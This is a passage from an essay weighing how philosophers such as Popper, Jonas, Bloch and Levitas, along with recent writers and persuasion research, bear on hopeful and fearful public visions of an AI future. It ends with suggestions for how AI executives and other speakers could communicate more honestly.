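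The fourth step holds only for people who refuse to revise the picture. Popper knew this, and he had ideals himself, including an international police force. But his warning is more relevant to superintelligence than to most politics. He objected that utopian planners would have to be all-knowing and all-powerful. A machine that pursued one fixed ideal might come much closer to being both than any politician, and it might not let people change their minds.

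Popper would have approved of curing cancer as a goal, but building a general superintelligence to do it is much less direct than the methods he recommended. His rule is less helpful for deciding how fast to develop AI. He said we should never balance one person's misery against another's happiness, but deciding whether to delay AI means weighing the deaths of sick people now against the possible deaths of everyone, and both are evils. If we followed Popper strictly, we would deal with AI fraud and ignore the largest danger, because nobody has experienced extinction. He probably didn't intend this, since he warned in the same address that the new weapons might destroy civilisation.

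### Jonas: listen to the worst forecast

Jonas published his main book on technology, *The Imperative of Responsibility*, in German in 1979. Its title answers Bloch's *The Principle of Hope*. Jonas argued that modern technology affects the whole planet and people not yet born, in ways beyond our ability to predict. He also thought we recognise evil much more easily than good, so imagining a loss teaches us what we value. He held that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence. The magazine TheCollector summarises his view as saying that the hope of a better life can't justify risking everything. He made an exception for averting a supreme evil, but not for pursuing the highest good, which people can live without. When forecasts conflict, he concluded, we should give more weight to the forecast of catastrophe.

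Fear for distant generations doesn't come naturally, so Hans Jonas thought we had a duty to evoke it by imagining their fate. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, compares this with Greta Thunberg telling an audience at Davos, "I want you to panic." People can't feel afraid on command, so Ferguson interprets the duty as one to reflect imaginatively, which may change what a person feels.

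Jonas's rule forbids accepting a chance of extinction in return for lifespans of 1,400 years. But the rule is hard to apply because it gives very little weight to how likely the worst case is. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, explains how this differs from the legal precautionary principle, under which officials take provisional measures and adjust them as scientists learn more. Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away, so the mere possibility of catastrophe was enough to forbid an action.

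Taken literally, the rule would block almost any powerful technology. Suppose 50 people each forecast the danger independently, and each has a 5 percent chance of wildly overestimating it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

so someone who always heeds the most alarming forecast will nearly always be heeding a mistake.

The rule also fails when both building AI and not building it risk extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI would add one percentage point to the chance of extinction this century but would also help people make vaccines and other defences that cut the chance from other causes from 4 percent to 2. Building it would lower the total from 4 percent to about 3. The worst forecasts give us reason to stop because of AI and to hurry because of pandemics. Jonas's exception for averting evil lets us consider both, but we need probabilities to decide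 which matters more.

Jonas's account of fear is more modest than his rule. He called fear "an extremely useful first word" but not the last, and he admitted that what people fear most isn't always what most deserves it. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) aptly use the term "charismatic extinction threats" for dangers that may attract more than their share of worry. On this reading, fear helps researchers decide where to look, and their findings should determine how worried everyone should be.

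He also argued that it would be unjust to mock alarmists whose predictions of disaster don't come true, because the "prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming" (quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books). That is fair if people acted on the warning. But if there has been no AI catastrophe by 2045, alarmists could say their warnings worked, and optimists could say there was never any danger. Both sides could avoid this dispute by saying now what evidence would show that the danger had passed.

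Jonas doubted that democracies could demand the sacrifices he thought necessary. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) discusses passages in which Jonas considers a benign tyranny and even Plato's "noble lie", a falsehood told for the public's good. Dinneen thinks Jonas also meant these passages as warnings, so that people would change willingly before they had to. Perhaps he did, but Popper's objection applies to fear as well, because a leader certain of catastrophe has the same motive to silence doubters as one certain of paradise.

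### Bloch, Polak and Levitas: people need something to compare the present with

Bloch, a German Marxist, wrote *The Principle of Hope* between 1938 and 1947, in exile in the United States. He thought people constantly anticipate a better life, in daydreams, fairy tales and politics. He distinguished wishful thinking from "concrete utopia", which builds on possibilities that already exist. In a 1964 conversation, published as Bloch and Adorno's *Something's Missing*, he complained that people had long used "merely utopian" to dismiss ideas. His friend Theodor Adorno was warier. He thought we know a good society mainly by rejecting what is wrong with this one, and that a finished picture of the good society diminishes the hope for it.

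In *The Image of the Future* (1955), the Dutch sociologist Polak claimed that a culture flourishes while its images of the future are hopeful and declines when they fade. Vicsek and Pinter describe these images, in his theory, as a source of energy around which societies invest and organise. But prosperity may make people more hopeful, and there are too few civilisations to separate cause from effect. Societies also do not always need more energy. AI already attracts enormous investment, and people who want to slow it down think too much effort is going into it.

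In *Utopia as Method* (2013), the British sociologist Levitas proposes identifying the picture of a good society implicit in a political programme, asking what kind of people would live in it and whether they would flourish, and then designing the institutions it would need. Applying this method to Altman's promise of abundant intelligence would mean asking what adults would do all day, who would own the data centres, and how citizens could get rid of the owners. Levitas treats a utopia as provisional and open to criticism, which answers Popper's claim that people can only proclaim ideals, not discuss them.

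People can criticise the present without a utopia in mind. Robert Williams, whom police arrested because facial recognition software misidentified him, did not need a picture of an ideal society to know that something was wrong. But choosing between futures takes more than recognising what is wrong now. If machines could do most jobs, someone would have to decide how people get an income and who controls the machines, and removing familiar evils one by one might not settle those questions.

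### Why described utopias put readers off

Anyone who takes up Levitas's method will have trouble making the result attractive. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Holden Karnofsky reports showing descriptions of utopias to several hundred people in an informal survey. None averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale. He thinks such descriptions nearly always sound dull because they leave out conflict, homogeneous because one way of life can't suit everybody, and alien because people value many things about their present lives that they can't easily name.

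His example is the novel *Walden Two*, about a community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest on art, chess and tennis. He thinks each sentence in a summary of it sounds like an improvement on most people's lives, but when he pictures the place he sees fake smiles and feels pressure not to complain. The highest-scoring description in his survey emphasised freedom to do as one likes, which surprised him because most respondents were on the political left. But a utopia made only of freedom is hard to picture, and adding specifics gives more people something to object to.

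Single features did much better. "No one goes hungry" and "there is no violent conflict" each averaged 4.5 or more, as Karnofsky reports in *Visualizing Utopia*. This supports Popper's view that people agree about evils more easily than about ideals. Some of the gap is arithmetic, though. If 90 percent of people like each of six features, and their tastes are independent, only

0.9⁶ ≈ 53 percent

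like all six. A full description gives readers more to dislike.

Karnofsky suggests offering a range of possible worlds, from today's world without cancer to a world of constant pleasure, which most people find horrible. He also imagines a waiting room with doors to several worlds, where people can come back and choose again. Much like Popper, he expects real improvement to come step by step, but he doesn't share Popper's worry that long-term ideals are especially dangerous. He points out that people with strong views about how others should live today are also tempted to think the end justifies the means.

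His findings give company leaders a reason to stay vague. A promise to cure disease pleases nearly everyone, while an honest, detailed account of an ordinary day in a world without jobs would lose support. But the detailed account is more useful to the public because it shows people what they would be agreeing to.

### Does AI safety need a picture of success?

Some people who fear extinction from AI also want more hopeful visions. In 2015 the philosopher Toby Ord and the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed the term "existential hope" for the chance of something extremely good happening, as a counterpart to existential risk. The Foresight Institute, co-founded by the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, now runs a programme called Existential Hope that encourages people to imagine good futures.

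In 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity that works on catastrophic risks, offered up to $100,000 in prizes for descriptions of a good world in 2045. Entrants had to assume that AGI had existed for at least five years and that there had been no major war or global catastrophe. They also had to write a timeline of how the world got there and explain how people had kept AGI safe. The timeline is the best part of the design, because it made entrants address the steps that speeches leave out. But the rules required a good outcome, so the entries are not evidence of how likely one is.

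The philosopher William MacAskill makes a more exact argument in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays. The value of the future is roughly the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future is if it does. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 percent, and a surviving humanity would achieve only 10 percent of the value it could. The expected value is

0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

If humanity has an 80 percent chance of avoiding extinction, and its future would then achieve 10 percent of its possible value, the expected value is 0.08. Removing all risk of extinction would raise this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible, with the risk unchanged, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. These figures are illustrative, and perfecting the future may be much harder than removing the risk. Someone who thinks that ordinary human life already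 achieves most of what matters might also replace the 10 percent with 90. Removing the risk would then gain 0.18, and perfecting the future only 0.08.

MacAskill thinks the best futures are a narrow target that people could easily miss, so he would aim first for a society that can keep learning and correct its course, rather than write a blueprint. Amodei is more confident, and suggested that attempts to imagine a good world lead to roughly the same place.

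Safety researchers can do a lot without a vision of a good future. Engineers can prevent plane crashes without knowing where passengers should go, and the smallpox campaign succeeded with the purely negative goal of eliminating a disease. But aligning a system powerful enough to reshape society requires asking what people want.

### Will companies use any attractive picture to sell speed?

Salvaggio (2025), in *Future Fatigue*, thinks hype about AI works because people have lost hope in democratic politics. The hype promises them better schools and health care without having to compromise with people they disagree with, while it attracts investors and keeps regulators away. He describes AI as a way of arranging likely words, which was too narrow a description even in 2025, but his political argument doesn't rely on it. He also criticises opponents of AI who want to abandon it altogether,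 because they too have given up on the public steering it.

If he is right, even a careful vision may end up serving companies that want to move fast. A charity might describe a world without malaria that took thirty years and a strong regulator to reach, and an executive could quote the description but leave out the thirty years and the regulator. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, the optimistic speech about jobs slightly reduced demand for government action, which suggests how such a quotation might help the executive.

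However, attractive pictures of a future with AI don't always encourage faster development. FLI ran its contest in 2022 and the next year organised an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Amodei's second essay on pacing also combines hope of cures with a plan to slow down. Warnings can be misused too, since one of the most common arguments for speed is the fear that a rival country will get there first.

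### What speakers could do differently

Speakers could attach probabilities and conditions to their promises. They may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less, but Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found little sign of this in experiments with 5,780 people. Giving a numerical range with a fact, such as an unemployment figure, reduced trust only slightly, while vague wording about uncertainty reduced it more. The experiments used facts about the present, so the results may not hold for forecasts about 2045. Others can most easily drop a condition when it comes at the end, so a speaker could build it into the promise itself: "if we fund the regulator, these drugs could reach patients by 2040."

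Declaring a financial interest protects an audience less than one might expect. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and their listeners didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. A journalist who finds an expert with no shares therefore helps the audience more than an executive who discloses owning some.

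When writers name the people who would lose, those people can object in time. Bellamy's readers could do this because he was open about the harsh parts of his utopia.

Presenting several futures may make any one of them less persuasive. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) found that explaining how one outcome could happen makes it seem more likely, and that thinking about another plausible outcome reduces this bias. In 1991 and 1992, 22 South Africans from across politics and business wrote the Mont Fleur scenarios, four possible futures for their country after apartheid. In one, called Icarus, a new government fulfilled popular hopes by spending heavily on the poor, and the economy then collapsed. The first democratic government was cautious with money. The scenarios may have contributed to this, but pressure from investors could also explain it. Similar scenarios for AI might include a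 future in which diseases disappear but voters lose their power.

Citizens can also write visions of the future themselves. In CIVISTI, a European project that began in 2008, groups of citizens in seven countries wrote 69 visions, which experts turned into advice on research policy. Vicsek and Pinter warn that such exercises matter only if the results reach wider public debate. Companies can also choose to use what the public writes. In 2023 Anthropic trained an experimental model on rules that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. Those rules covered a chatbot's behaviour, but the participants did not decide whether or how fast to build its successor.

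Finally, speakers could state the other side's case and answer it. Daniel O'Keefe (1999) pooled about a hundred studies and found that messages raising and refuting opposing arguments are more persuasive than one-sided messages. Outside advertising, messages that mention objections without answering them are less persuasive than one-sided ones. That gives an executive who has no good answer on safety a reason to leave the subject out. Answering the other side can also make a message's effect last. In 1953 Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis reported that a one-sided programme about Soviet atomic bombs lost nearly all its effect once students heard the opposing case, while a two-sided one kept most of it.

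A persuasive message isn't necessarily honest, and a skilled propagandist can also refute objections. Popper thought that argument differs from propaganda in that the speaker is also ready to be convinced. Listeners can test this by asking what would change the speaker's mind. If an executive says, before a model is trained, which test result would make the company stop, listeners have an answer they can check.
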